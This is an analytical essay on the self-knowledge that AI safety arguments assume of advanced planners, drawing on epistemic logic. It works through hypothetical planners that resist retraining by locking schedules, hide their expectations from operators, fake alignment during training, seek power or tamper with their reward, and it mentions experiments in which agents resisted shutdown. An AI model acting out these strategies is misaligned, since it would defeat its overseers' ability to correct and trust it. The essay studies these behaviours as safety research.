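# How much self-knowledge to assume of advanced AI planners in safety analysis

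## What it means for a planner to know its own beliefs

AI safety researchers often have to predict the behavior of systems more capable than any they can test. They usually suppose a system with some goal and some abilities, then reason about what it would do, such as whether it would resist shutdown or behave well only while someone is watching. Every such argument includes premises about what the system believes, both about the outside world and about itself. Premises about the system's self-knowledge are easy to leave unstated because they look harmless, but they can change the conclusion. For example, a system that is able to block an update that would remove its goal has no reason to do so if it has not worked out what the update will do.

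Self-knowledge here means a planner's true beliefs about itself, including about its own beliefs, goals, situation and future behaviour. A planner can have a lot of one kind of self-knowledge and none of another. The tools for distinguishing these kinds come largely from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces the modern field to work by G. H. von Wright in 1951 and Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*.

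### Planners, beliefs and knowledge

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes a planner as a system that uses a model of the world to predict what its actions would lead to, and chooses actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria. A person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it is a clear example. The Go program AlphaGo also qualifies. A thermostat does not, and neither does a language model that writes a business plan on request, since it does not write the plan in order to choose its own actions. Carlsmith does not require a planner to maximise a formal utility function or plan all the time, and its inner workings can take any form close enough to this description to justify the same predictions.

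The definition doesn't require a planner's model to include the planner itself, so a system can be skilled at planning without any self-knowledge. AlphaGo's model, for example, covers only the Go board. Carlsmith uses a separate term, strategic awareness, for planners whose models also cover the effects of gaining or losing power in the real world. Such a planner could work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could.

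The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) uses "planner" more narrowly, for the part of a system that chooses, and "world model" for the part that predicts. According to the survey, treating the two as one obscures whether a failure came from a wrong prediction or a wrong objective. The wider use of "planner", which covers both parts, is more useful for questions about belief, because a belief is part of the world model but affects what the system chooses.

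Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs at all. Ward (2025) reviews the main views in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*. On a dispositional view, what a system believes depends on how it is disposed to act. On a representational view, a belief requires the right kind of internal representation. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the most permissive, since it lets us ascribe a belief whenever doing so is a useful way to describe the system. Dennett's version is enough for safety arguments because they use beliefs to predict actions. Saying that a planner believes a door is locked roughly means that we expect it to compare plans as if the door were locked.

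A planner's belief counts as knowledge only if it is true. Philosophers usually require more than true belief, such as good grounds, but the truth requirement matters most for the logic.

### The Friday example

Take a planner that runs a greenhouse. Its present goal is the largest possible harvest by the end of the year. Its operators would now prefer it to save water, and the planner holds two beliefs:

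- "I will be retrained on Friday."
- "If I am retrained, I will drop my present goal."

Does the planner believe that it will drop its goal? Does it believe that it believes this? And what does it do on Thursday?

The planner may hold both beliefs without having drawn the conclusion, although the step is so short that most readers will answer yes to the opening question without noticing they have taken it. The planner may have learned the date from a maintenance calendar and the conditional from a document about training methods, and never have had reason to consult both at once. Whether it believes that it believes the conclusion is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether its model of the world includes anything about its own beliefs.

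*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives an everyday example of each gap. In the first, someone knows today's date, today's weekday and the rules of the calendar. That is enough to work out the weekday of 26 July 5018, yet almost nobody knows it, so people do not know everything that follows from what they know. In the second, a pupil cannot answer a question but finds after some further questions that he can. Apparently he knew the answer without knowing that he knew it. The two gaps are distinct, because self-scrutiny alone would not reveal the weekday and better arithmetic would not have helped the pupil.

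### Four kinds of self-knowledge

Logic deals mainly with beliefs about beliefs, but self-knowledge includes more than that. Ward divides self-knowledge into four kinds. He wants to know when an AI system would count as a person, but the division works just as well without that question.

An agent learns facts about itself in the same way it learns anything else. A person learns about their own body from an anatomy textbook, and a language model can pick up details of its architecture from its training data. An agent can know such facts without realising that they are about itself. In the greenhouse, a belief of this kind might be that all controllers of a certain series go in for retraining on Friday.

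Self-location supplies the missing belief, "I am a controller of that series." Ward borrows a story from the philosopher John Perry, who notices that someone is leaving a trail of sugar through a shop and then realises that he is the one leaving it. He has learned nothing new about the sugar, but now he has a reason to stop. In Ward's machine version, a system knows that certain systems should send their users regular updates, but it may send none because it does not know that it is one of them.

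A system introspects when it learns about itself from internal information, without relying on its training data or the text in its context. The greenhouse planner would introspect if it examined its own state and found an expectation that it will drop its goal.

Self-reflection is the fullest form of self-knowledge. A planner capable of it can examine its beliefs and values, consider how it came by them, and change them as a result. It might consider whether the harvest is worth pursuing or is only a goal left over from earlier training. Ward points out that work on AI agents often treats their goals as fixed, whereas an agent could change its own goals through self-reflection. If the greenhouse planner had reflected on Wednesday and given up the harvest by itself, Friday's retraining would not have removed a goal it still valued.

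Logicians use "introspection" to mean a true belief about one's own belief, however it arose, whereas Ward uses the word for the source of that belief. A planner that learns what it believes by reading a log kept by its operators could therefore meet the logicians' condition without introspecting in Ward's sense.

### Possible worlds

In the standard model of belief, an agent believes whatever holds in every "world", or way things might be, that it considers possible. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Zoe can hear a hen clucking in a yard that she cannot see, and any dog in the yard would keep silent. What she hears fits both a world with a hen and a dog and a world with a hen but no dog. She knows that there is a hen because both worlds contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog because only one of them contains a dog.

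The Friday example needs three worlds. Picture them as three boxes in a row:

- World 1: the retraining happens and the goal goes.
- World 2: the retraining happens and the goal survives.
- World 3: the retraining does not happen and the goal survives.

(A fourth world, in which the goal is lost without any retraining, would change nothing here.) On Monday, the planner knows nothing about the matter and considers all three worlds possible. The belief that retraining would make it lose the goal rules out World 2, and the belief that the retraining will happen rules out World 3. Only World 1 is left, and the goal is lost there, so by the rule the planner believes that it will lose its goal.

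The conclusion didn't have to be added separately. The goal is lost in every world where both starting beliefs are true, so any circle of worlds that makes the planner hold those beliefs also makes it hold the conclusion. This model therefore can't represent a planner that holds both beliefs but hasn't drawn the conclusion.

*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) uses the same structure, a set of worlds with a subset that the agent considers possible. The planner can have false beliefs when the actual world is outside that subset. Suppose the operators have quietly cancelled the retraining. The actual world is then World 3, which lies outside the circle, and the planner is wrong about both Friday and its goal. If the circle always includes the actual world, everything the planner believes is true. If the circle is empty, the planner believes every statement, including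 contradictions, because the circle contains no world in which a statement could be false.

The simple picture also implies that the planner believes that it has the beliefs it has. There is only one circle, and it is the same in every world. So if the planner believes it will drop its goal, then "the planner believes it will drop its goal" is true in every world inside the circle. By the rule that the planner believes whatever is true in all those worlds, it believes that too.

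To describe a planner that is unaware of some of its own beliefs, logicians use a more general structure, the Kripke model, in which each world has arrows to the worlds the agent considers possible there. In an example with three worlds, the planner is retrained and drops its goal in A and B, while in C it is not retrained and keeps its goal. A is the actual world. In A, the planner considers A and B possible; in B, it would consider B and C possible; and in C, only C. The planner in A therefore believes that it will drop its goal, since it does so in both A and B. In B it would not believe this, because it would consider C possible. Since the planner in A cannot rule out B, it does not believe that it has the belief that it will drop its goal, even though it does have it.

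### The axioms and the systems built from them

Logicians state these features as axioms, most of which correspond to a condition on the arrows. In the table, Bp means "the planner believes p", Kp means "the planner knows p", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". K by itself is also the name of an axiom.

| Name | In symbols | Plain reading | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | If the planner believes that p implies q, and believes p, it believes q | None: it holds in every such model |
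| T | Kp → p | What the planner knows is true | Every world has an arrow to itself |
| D | ¬B(p and ¬p) | The planner does not believe a contradiction | Every world has at least one arrow leading out |
| 4 (positive introspection) | Bp → BBp | If the planner believes p, it believes that it believes p | Where two arrows in a row lead, a single arrow leads too |
| 5 (negative introspection) | ¬Bp → B¬Bp | If the planner does not believe p, it believes that it does not | Any two worlds reached from the same world have arrows to each other |
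| Necessitation (a rule) | From a proof of p, infer Bp | The planner believes everything the logic can prove | None |

Axioms K, 4 and 5 and the rule of necessitation have exact counterparts for knowledge, with "knows" in place of "believes". But axiom T holds only for knowledge. Applied to belief, it would make the planner infallible, so logics of belief use the weaker axiom D instead.

Necessitation makes the planner believe every truth that logic alone can establish, such as "either the retraining happens or it does not." It does not make the planner believe other truths, such as "the retraining happens" when that is true.

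Together, axiom K and necessitation yield closure, the assumption that a planner believes whatever follows logically from what it believes. Suppose a planner believes p, and q follows logically from p. Then "p implies q" is a logical truth, so the planner believes it by necessitation and believes q by axiom K. Closure and belief in every logical truth together make up logical omniscience, which no finite reasoner achieves. The Friday example assumes much less, because the planner already believes the conditional and needs only one use of axiom K to reach the conclusion.

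Three combinations of axioms recur throughout the literature, each added to ordinary propositional logic and necessitation. S4 consists of K, T and 4. S5 consists of K, T and 5, and axiom 4 follows because arrows that meet the conditions for T and 5 also meet the condition for 4. KD45 consists of K, D, 4 and 5. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) describes S5 as the standard logic of knowledge and KD45 as the standard logic of belief, although van Ditmarsch and colleagues rate negative introspection the most debatable of the axioms. In Halpern and Pucella's single-circle picture, KD45 allows any non-empty circle, while S5 requires the circle to contain every world in the diagram, including the actual one. An analyst who models the greenhouse planner with KD45 therefore assumes that the answer to both questions about its beliefs is yes, before examining the planner.

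### What the planner does on Thursday

Suppose that on Thursday the planner can either water as usual or lock the watering schedule for the rest of the year, so that the schedule outlasts the retraining.

If the planner does not believe that it will drop its goal, it waters as usual. It may still react to Friday in small ways, such as watering early in case the retraining takes all morning. But when it compares plans for the year, it has no reason to expect a system with a different goal to be in charge from Friday on, so it gains nothing by locking the schedule. Logicians distinguish explicit beliefs, which are available for choosing actions, from implicit ones, which only follow from explicit beliefs. Here the belief that the goal will be lost is only implicit, so it does not change what the planner does on Thursday.

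Negative introspection could change this. A planner that correctly believes it lacks the belief can treat what will happen to its goal as an open question and spend part of Thursday investigating it. Since the answer is one step away, the planner would probably find it soon.

If the planner does believe that it will drop its goal, locking the schedule is the better choice by the goal it has on Thursday. It expects a good harvest if it locks the schedule, and a poor one if it waters as usual, because the controller would then save water from Friday onward. The planner needs no belief about its own beliefs to reach this conclusion, because it reasons only about what will happen on Friday.

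If the planner also believes that it holds this belief, it can make plans about the belief itself. It can foresee that operators who learned of its expectation would check what it did on Thursday. It might then deny the expectation when asked, or it might equally tell the operators that it expects to lose its goal and so has a motive to interfere. The planner needs a belief about its own beliefs to set out to hide the expectation, but not to hide the locked schedule.

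All of this assumes that the planner has a goal that extends beyond Friday and can do something on Thursday to further it. A planner whose only goal was to finish Thursday's watering would water as usual whatever it believed about Friday. So if nothing unusual happens on Thursday, an operator cannot conclude that the planner has failed to work out what is coming. The planner may have worked it out but had no reason to act on it, or had a reason but found no action that would help.

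## What the main safety arguments assume a planner knows about itself

The greenhouse planner locks its watering schedule because it expects to lose its goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom think that almost any sufficiently capable planner would have a similar reason to protect its goals, whatever they were. Three other arguments are about as common in the literature on AI risk: that planners that understand power will seek it, that a trained system may behave well only to avoid modification, and that an advanced agent will interfere with its own reward.

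Depending on the argument, the planner may have to know its goal, infer distant consequences of its beliefs, predict its later self, or work out that it is in training. In the lists below, "(self)" marks each premise about what the planner believes about itself.

### Planners will protect their goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation, improve themselves and clarify their goals. He called these tendencies drives, by which he meant only that a system will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the name goal-content integrity to the tendency to preserve final goals, the ones a planner pursues for their own sake. (A planner will happily drop a subgoal when it learns something new, so the argument doesn't apply to subgoals.) Spelled out, the argument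 has six premises:

1. The planner has a final goal that extends into the future.
2. It judges the whole future by the goal it has now.
3. It expects that some event or choice would change its goal. (self)
4. It can predict roughly what it would do later with its present goal and with the changed one. (self)
5. It works out that its present goal would fare worse after the change.
6. It sees a way to prevent the change that costs less than the loss. (self)

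A planner can meet premise 4 without being able to state its goal. The greenhouse planner could rate a poor harvest as a bad outcome, and expect to keep watering if nothing changes, without having the belief "my goal is a large harvest". But if it has no idea how it would behave under either goal, it can't tell that the change matters. Bostrom suggests that something like this happens in people, who often seem content to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are.

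Omohundro treats self-knowledge partly as a conclusion of his argument. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, he points out that a change to a system's own software affects everything it does afterwards, so the system will want to understand itself in detail before it changes anything. Its designers may have left its goals implicit in an algorithm, but it will foresee that its later versions will modify themselves too, which gives it a reason to make its present goals explicit. This is plausible for a planner that already counts its own software among the things its actions can change. The argument does not explain how a planner comes to see itself that way, and AlphaGo has no incentive to start doing so because its model covers only the board.

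Bostrom argues that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise its instrumental reasons, meaning its reasons to do something as a means to its goals. He therefore concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence. His assumption about intelligence is weaker than closure, since it makes recognition more likely without guaranteeing it, but it supports a similar inference, from "goal preservation would help this planner" to "this planner will notice that it would".

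However, greater self-knowledge doesn't always favour keeping a goal. Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions. A planner might make a threat or promise credible by adopting a new goal, such as retaliating against anyone who harms it, and showing others that it has done so. It might delete part of a complicated goal to save storage. It might also have a goal about its own goals, like a person who wants to become more compassionate. Changing a goal to make a commitment takes more self-knowledge than keeping the old one, because the planner has to predict how it will act after the change and how others will interpret it.

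Later work has found more support for goal preservation than for some other supposedly universal subgoals. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested several of these subgoals by using decision theory to ask what a rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow found a bias towards preserving desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later. He found no bias towards survival, and would give no better than even odds that such an agent chooses to promote its own survival.

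Premise 2 is more disputed. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires a planner to take suitable means to the goals it has, but never to keep those goals. A planner that gives up its goal on Monday no longer has that goal on Tuesday, so on Tuesday it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. They say the planner never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

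In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a critic replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest before the second unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first. The critic thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue and is choosing something that will prevent it. But the critic stipulates that Marian knows what will happen if she doesn't press the button. If she didn't know, failing to press it would be no more irrational than failing to avoid an accident nobody could foresee, so the critic's defence of goal preservation needs premise 3 as much as the original argument did.

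Another participant put the dispute over premise 2 in symbols. Let s₁, s₂, … be the states of the world at successive times, and let V₀ be how the planner currently values them. One kind of planner maximises V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …, so it applies its current values to every later state and has a reason to protect them. Another kind maximises V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …, where V₁ and V₂ are whatever values it will hold at the time. This second planner would not protect its goal and would, if it could, give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy. Formal models of self-modification depend on the same choice. A different commenter suspected that Southan's argument only works for a planner that ignores the future or doesn't judge it by its current goal. Southan denied assuming either. He suggested that a planner could judge the future by its current goal and still treat that goal's failure as irrelevant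 in a future where it no longer has the goal, though he allowed that this might be a version of the commenter's second case.

The participant who wrote the formulas thought developers would probably build planners that apply today's values throughout, since people roughly do this and current AI systems seem to do it a little too. Southan found this plausible but observed that the argument is narrower than the one Omohundro and Bostrom wanted, because it depends on what AI systems turn out to be like. That seems right. Even complete self-knowledge would not settle premise 2, since a planner could predict its later self perfectly and still not care today what happens to today's goal.

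### Planners with strategic awareness will seek power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith argues from six premises. The first two are that by 2070 it will be feasible to build highly capable planners with strategic awareness, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that planners that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. The last three are that some deployed planners will seek power and do great damage, that their power-seeking will grow until humanity is permanently disempowered, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later.

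Of the six, only the first says what the planners know. The fourth, that some planners will seek power, rests on a shorter piece of reasoning about a single planner:

1. The planner has an objective that its designers did not intend.
2. More power would help it achieve that objective.
3. Its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining or keeping power would lead to. (self, in part)
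4. It uses that model when it makes plans.
5. Nothing else it values outweighs the gain.

Premise 3, strategic awareness, mostly concerns the outside world, but it also covers what would happen if the planner had more computing power or resisted shutdown. So the planner's model must include the planner, at least as something that has resources and that people can switch off. Carlsmith requires little beyond this. His planners need not be able to modify themselves, and their objectives need not be simple, long-term or the same in every situation.

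Chin's recent restatement, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), makes a similar assumption. Experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research have found current AI agents resisting deactivation in adversarial settings. Chin attributes this to goal-directed activity combined with tools and situational awareness, and denies that a survival instinct plays any part.

The informal argument also assumes, though this is easy to miss, that the agent expects to keep the same goals. The assumption is easier to see in a formal defence, Tarsney's (2025) *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney represents the agent's situation as a tree, with branches for its choices and for chance events, and final outcomes at the tips. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. To model ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws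 this function at random, with no outcome favoured over another. At each choice the agent takes the branch with the highest expected utility, assuming that it will keep maximising the same utility function afterwards.

That is a prediction about its later self, and the greenhouse planner can't make it. Suppose the planner could acquire a second water tank on Thursday, but a controller that prefers to save water would take charge of the tank from Friday. The tank might then do nothing for the harvest. A planner that expects to lose its goal has less reason to gather power than one that expects to keep its goal, unless it can use the power before the change or to prevent the change. Carlsmith's planner doesn't have to reason explicitly about this. But an analyst who predicts that it will gather resources for later use assumes either that its goal is stable or that the planner expects the goal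 to be stable.

Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may have limited predictive use. Often one can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since such power serves almost any goal.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents will not necessarily pursue power just because it would be useful to them. He says Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power would help achieve many goals with the claim that many agents will pursue it. Thorstad would find money useful, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point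 of disempowering humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about survival, which can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set.

These are objections to premise 5, and they would hold even for a planner with perfect self-knowledge. Premise 3 involves a different gap between what is useful to a planner and what it pursues, because a planner can fail to notice what would be useful. *The Veto Variable* treats the effect of shutdown separately from the agent's view of it. For any goal that takes time, shutting the agent down early lowers its success "by entailment", whatever the agent thinks. The paper then adds a premise that the agent counts this as a loss. If closure held, a planner that believed it would be shut down early, and knew how long its goal would take, would automatically believe that it would do less well. A real planner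 might not draw that conclusion, so the claim that it does needs an argument.

### A trained system may behave well to avoid modification

Training is the process most likely to change a planner's goals, so the next argument combines goal preservation with a particular situation. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues consider a training process that rewards one objective and happens to produce a planner with another. They call the planner a mesa-optimizer, and what training rewards the base objective. If the planner knows enough about its situation, it may do what training rewards in order to keep its own goal, a possibility they named deceptive alignment. They give three conditions, which are premises 2 to 4 here:

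1. Training produces a planner whose goal differs from the base objective.
2. The goal extends across parameter updates, the adjustments that training makes to the system.
3. The planner can model the fact that training selects it for some objective, and has some idea what the objective is. (self)
4. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually. (self)
5. It concludes that good performance now will serve its own goal later. (self)

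If premise 2 fails, the planner doesn't care what an update does and pursues its own goal from the start. If premise 3 fails, it sees no reason to give anything up now, because it thinks the future doesn't depend on what it does in this episode. If premise 4 fails, waiting brings no benefit.

The paper illustrates this with a robot on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as many times as possible. It has two training episodes, then three deployment episodes with no further updates. If the robot goes to B in training, an update makes it go to A from then on, so it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and can reach B three times in deployment.

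Hubinger and colleagues stipulate that the robot knows all of these facts, which is a lot of self-knowledge. Much of it turns out to be unnecessary:

- The robot needs no concept of a trainer or a training algorithm. It can learn that certain behaviour leads to certain changes in the way it learns any other regularity.
- It need not think of the updated system as itself. It can see a series of successors and care about what they do.
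- Its expectation that the threat will end can be false. Premise 4 asks for a belief, and a robot that wrongly thought training was about to stop could behave in the same way.

The robot can even be unsure whether it is still in training. Suppose it knows everything else but can't tell one episode from another, so the best it can do is go to B with some fixed probability p each time. With probability 1 − (1 − p)² it goes to B during training, which gives it one visit. Otherwise it reaches deployment with its goal intact and expects 3p visits there. The expected total is

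1 − (1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p)²,

which is largest when p is 5/9, or about 0.56. (Hubinger and colleagues give about 0.61.) The gamble yields about 1.13 visits on average, compared with one for always going to B and three for a robot that knows which episode it is in. So the robot still has an incentive to go to A some of the time, but without self-location nearly all the benefit of waiting is gone.

Hubinger and colleagues think that training might give such a planner some of its self-knowledge directly, because any information about the base objective can improve performance. The planner might also learn about itself from its inputs. For example, a system that forecasts technology shares could receive data about current AI and learn about its own situation. It might also reason from the tasks it gets, or from how well it seems to be designed for them, though they think this would take a much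 more advanced system. A planner that reasons with probabilities should also give at least some chance to training ending, as it should to any regularity eventually breaking.

The planner also has to know something about its own goal, since it must be able to tell that training would change that goal. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a planner whose goal matches the base objective has a reason to find out what that objective is, because until then it can't know whether training will modify it.

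Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would be badly misaligned, partly because language models understand moral considerations so well. When he asked GPT-4o, an older model, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research and explained why. But Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a system that has taken on the base objective as its own goal and one that has only learned what that objective is. A model that understands what people want could be either. Thorstad's exchange is some evidence against the crude failures he has in mind, in which a system misreads its instructions. We can infer little from it about deceptive alignment, since premise 3 already assumes that the planner has a fair idea of what training rewards.

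### An advanced agent will intervene in its own reward

The fourth argument starts from a planner that does not know its goal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that learns what to aim for from observations such as rewards. Suppose people send it a large reward whenever something in the world satisfies them. The agent can hypothesize that its goal is to bring about whatever satisfied them, or that its goal is for the reward signal itself to arrive. Every reward it has received fits both hypotheses. If it can find out which is right without giving up much, it has a reason to try interfering with the signal.

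Cohen lists six assumptions behind this conclusion in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does. (self, in part)
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding. (self)
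3. It probably has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal.
4. The experiment that would separate the two hypotheses costs little according to both.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with enough available actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

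The last two assumptions concern only capability. Assumption 1 concerns the self only because the environment here includes the route by which the reward reaches the agent. An agent that thought of the world as a chessboard would not model that route. Cohen uses this case to show how assumption 3 can fail. For an agent that has only ever seen chess, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving the Earth, a computer and a particular memory cell. He expects the bias toward the simpler hypothesis to weaken in agents that must deal with the real world to be useful.

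Assumption 2 requires more self-knowledge than its wording suggests. In a footnote, Bostrom gives the usual measure of the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by deciding with the information than without it. Information that will never affect a decision has no value by this measure. So an agent that values an experiment has to represent its own uncertainty and expect that the result will change its beliefs and that it will act on the new ones.

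Cohen is less sure of this assumption than of some others. He gives a 10% chance that assumption 1 fails for at least one in twenty of the advanced agents he is concerned with, but a 40% chance that assumption 2 fails for at least two in five. He meant these figures to lean towards optimism. Assumption 2 could fail, for example, if developers keep an agent close to imitating people, as some already do for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

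Omohundro reached a milder conclusion about reward because he started from a planner whose goal is already settled. He imagined a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to make that number as large as possible, it will increase the number directly, but if its goal is to win games, it gains nothing by doing so. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent that learns its goal from rewards can never be certain which of these two goals it has.

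### The premises side by side

| Argument | Must it know its goal? | Must it draw distant consequences? | Must it predict its later self? | Must it locate itself in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal preservation (Omohundro, Bostrom) | Partly: it must foresee what it would do with and without the goal | Yes: from a change of goal to results long afterwards | Yes: the argument fails otherwise | No, unless training is what threatens the goal |
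| Power-seeking (*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*) | No: it only has to plan by it | Yes: about what power would make possible | Yes, though it may simply take for granted that its goal will last | No, but it must represent itself as something people can turn off |
| Deceptive alignment (*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*) | Partly: it must see that training would change it | Yes: across many updates | Yes: both modified and unmodified | Yes, but it need not know whether training is over |
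| Reward intervention (Cohen and colleagues) | No: the argument depends on its uncertainty | Yes: about where rewards come from | Yes: it must expect to act on what it learns | No, but it must represent how the reward reaches it |

None of the four arguments requires logical omniscience. Each requires the planner to complete one particular chain of reasoning, which it could do while missing most of what follows from its beliefs. Only the argument about reward requires beliefs about beliefs, because the agent has to recognise what it doesn't know in order to value finding out. In the other three, the planner reasons about its goals and future actions, and the greenhouse planner showed that it can do this without any view about what it currently believes.

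### Belief, or behaviour that looks like it

The table describes beliefs, but a safety analyst mainly wants to predict behaviour. Carlsmith counts a planner as strategically aware if it either has the right sort of model or comes "close enough to make no predictive difference". By that standard, an argument can still hold if the planner lacks the explicit belief, provided something else produces the same behaviour in the situations that matter.

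Training might be that something else. Carlsmith raises this possibility in a footnote, asking whether one could restate the case for power-seeking in terms of how trained behaviour carries over to new situations, with less talk of agency and objectives. He is open to this but thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on the expectation that something like planning will develop. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to expect learned habits instead. On its account, an intelligent agent has many values, which direct its attention to steps that have seemed effective in the past rather than to every step that might in theory serve a single overriding goal.

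An AI system might even try to stay in operation without having to work out that survival is useful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that people might deliberately give a system the goal of self-preservation, in some cases because they want to interact with something more like a person.

A toy example from Hubinger and colleagues shows when the difference matters. In training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system whose goal is to have the lamp on and a system whose goal is to press the button behave identically in training. If someone unplugs the lamp, only the second has a reason to keep pressing. "No predictive difference" therefore always means no difference over some range of situations, and the arguments about advanced AI mostly concern situations outside the range anyone has observed.

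Power-seeking could fairly often come from habit instead of belief. Many tasks reward a system for gathering money, information or computing time, so it might keep gathering them wherever it can. The prediction that it will seek power would still mostly hold, but a system acting from habit would also gather resources that were useless to it, and might miss a kind of power that never came up in training.

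Goal preservation is harder to explain this way, because ordinary training presumably gives a system few chances to protect its goal and little reward for doing so. The greenhouse planner locked its schedule in response to the retraining planned for Friday. If its operators told it on Thursday morning that they had cancelled the retraining, a planner acting on its belief would leave the schedule alone, while a system that had only learned to lock schedules before maintenance would probably lock it anyway.

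Cohen has discussed the argument about reward with critics who say that advanced agents won't be trying to get reward at all. He agrees that this can be true of a chess program, which may collect reward just by trying to win. But he asks them to imagine an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, he argues, it must test ideas about where reward comes from. His critics reply that people manage by starting with ideas of what counts as success and adjusting them for each new game. Cohen thinks this amounts to testing ideas about where reward comes from, since the score is the agent's evidence of success. He also thinks that an agent which has found this strategy effective in games would try it elsewhere.

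His example shows that such an agent needs explicit hypotheses about the source of its score, but not that it values the score for its own sake. An agent that treats the score as evidence of playing well could make the same moves as one that wants the score to rise, as long as playing is the only way to raise it. The argument concerns situations where another way exists, and there the two agents would act differently.

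Deceptive alignment depends most heavily on explicit belief, because it predicts that behaviour will change in deployment. A habit could explain good behaviour in training as well as a plan could, since training rewards that behaviour, but it would not explain the predicted change. In the grid example, training rewards going to A and never rewards going to B, so a robot that had only acquired a habit would probably keep going to A once the updates stopped. It might still go to B if its training happened to carry over to new conditions that way, but there would be no reason to expect this to start when the threat of modification ended.

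## Knowing what follows from one's beliefs

All four safety arguments require the planner to infer a consequence from some of its beliefs, sometimes through a long chain of reasoning. In the standard model of belief, every agent is logically omniscient, which means it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Most logicians regard this as a defect, since no person or machine reasons that well, and since the 1970s they have proposed many models without it. These models differ in how they explain a planner's failure to see a consequence, and they can predict different behaviour for the same planner.

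### Why possible worlds make every agent omniscient

Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, gives a proof of only a few lines. In this model, an agent believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible.

1. Suppose the agent believes every statement in some set Ψ.
2. Then all of Ψ is true in each world the agent considers possible.
3. Suppose a statement φ follows logically from Ψ. This means that φ is true in every world where all of Ψ is true.
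4. So φ is true in each world the agent considers possible, and the agent believes φ.

The proof doesn't depend on how hard it is to derive φ from Ψ, so the agent believes a consequence that would take a mathematician ten years to derive just as it believes an obvious one. If Ψ is empty, φ is a logical truth, so the agent also believes every logical truth. If two statements are logically equivalent, the agent believes both or neither.

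The proof also doesn't use the axioms about introspection or consistency, so dropping them doesn't solve the problem. Even a weaker logic may still assume that agents know too much. Duc's *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents* gives the example of Hector Levesque's logic of explicit belief. An agent in that logic can miss some truths of classical logic, but it still knows every theorem of relevance logic, which no real agent does.

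### Why no finite planner can be omniscient

There are infinitely many logical truths, so a planner with finite memory can't store them all. Nor can it always work out a consequence of its beliefs when it needs one. For example, every game of chess eventually ends, so the rules alone determine the best moves in every position. A planner that knew everything that follows from its beliefs would know the perfect strategy if it knew the rules. Real players, human or machine, know the rules and still lose, because there are far too many positions to check. The rules of Go also determine perfect play, yet AlphaGo needed a great deal of training to play well.

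Modern cryptography also depends on people being unable to work out everything that follows from what they know. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message often has all the information needed to work out what it says, but without the secret key the calculation would take too long. Halpern and Pucella point out that anyone who studies security wants to reason about adversaries that can't factor very large numbers. A logically omniscient adversary could factor any number, so no code of this kind would be safe from it.

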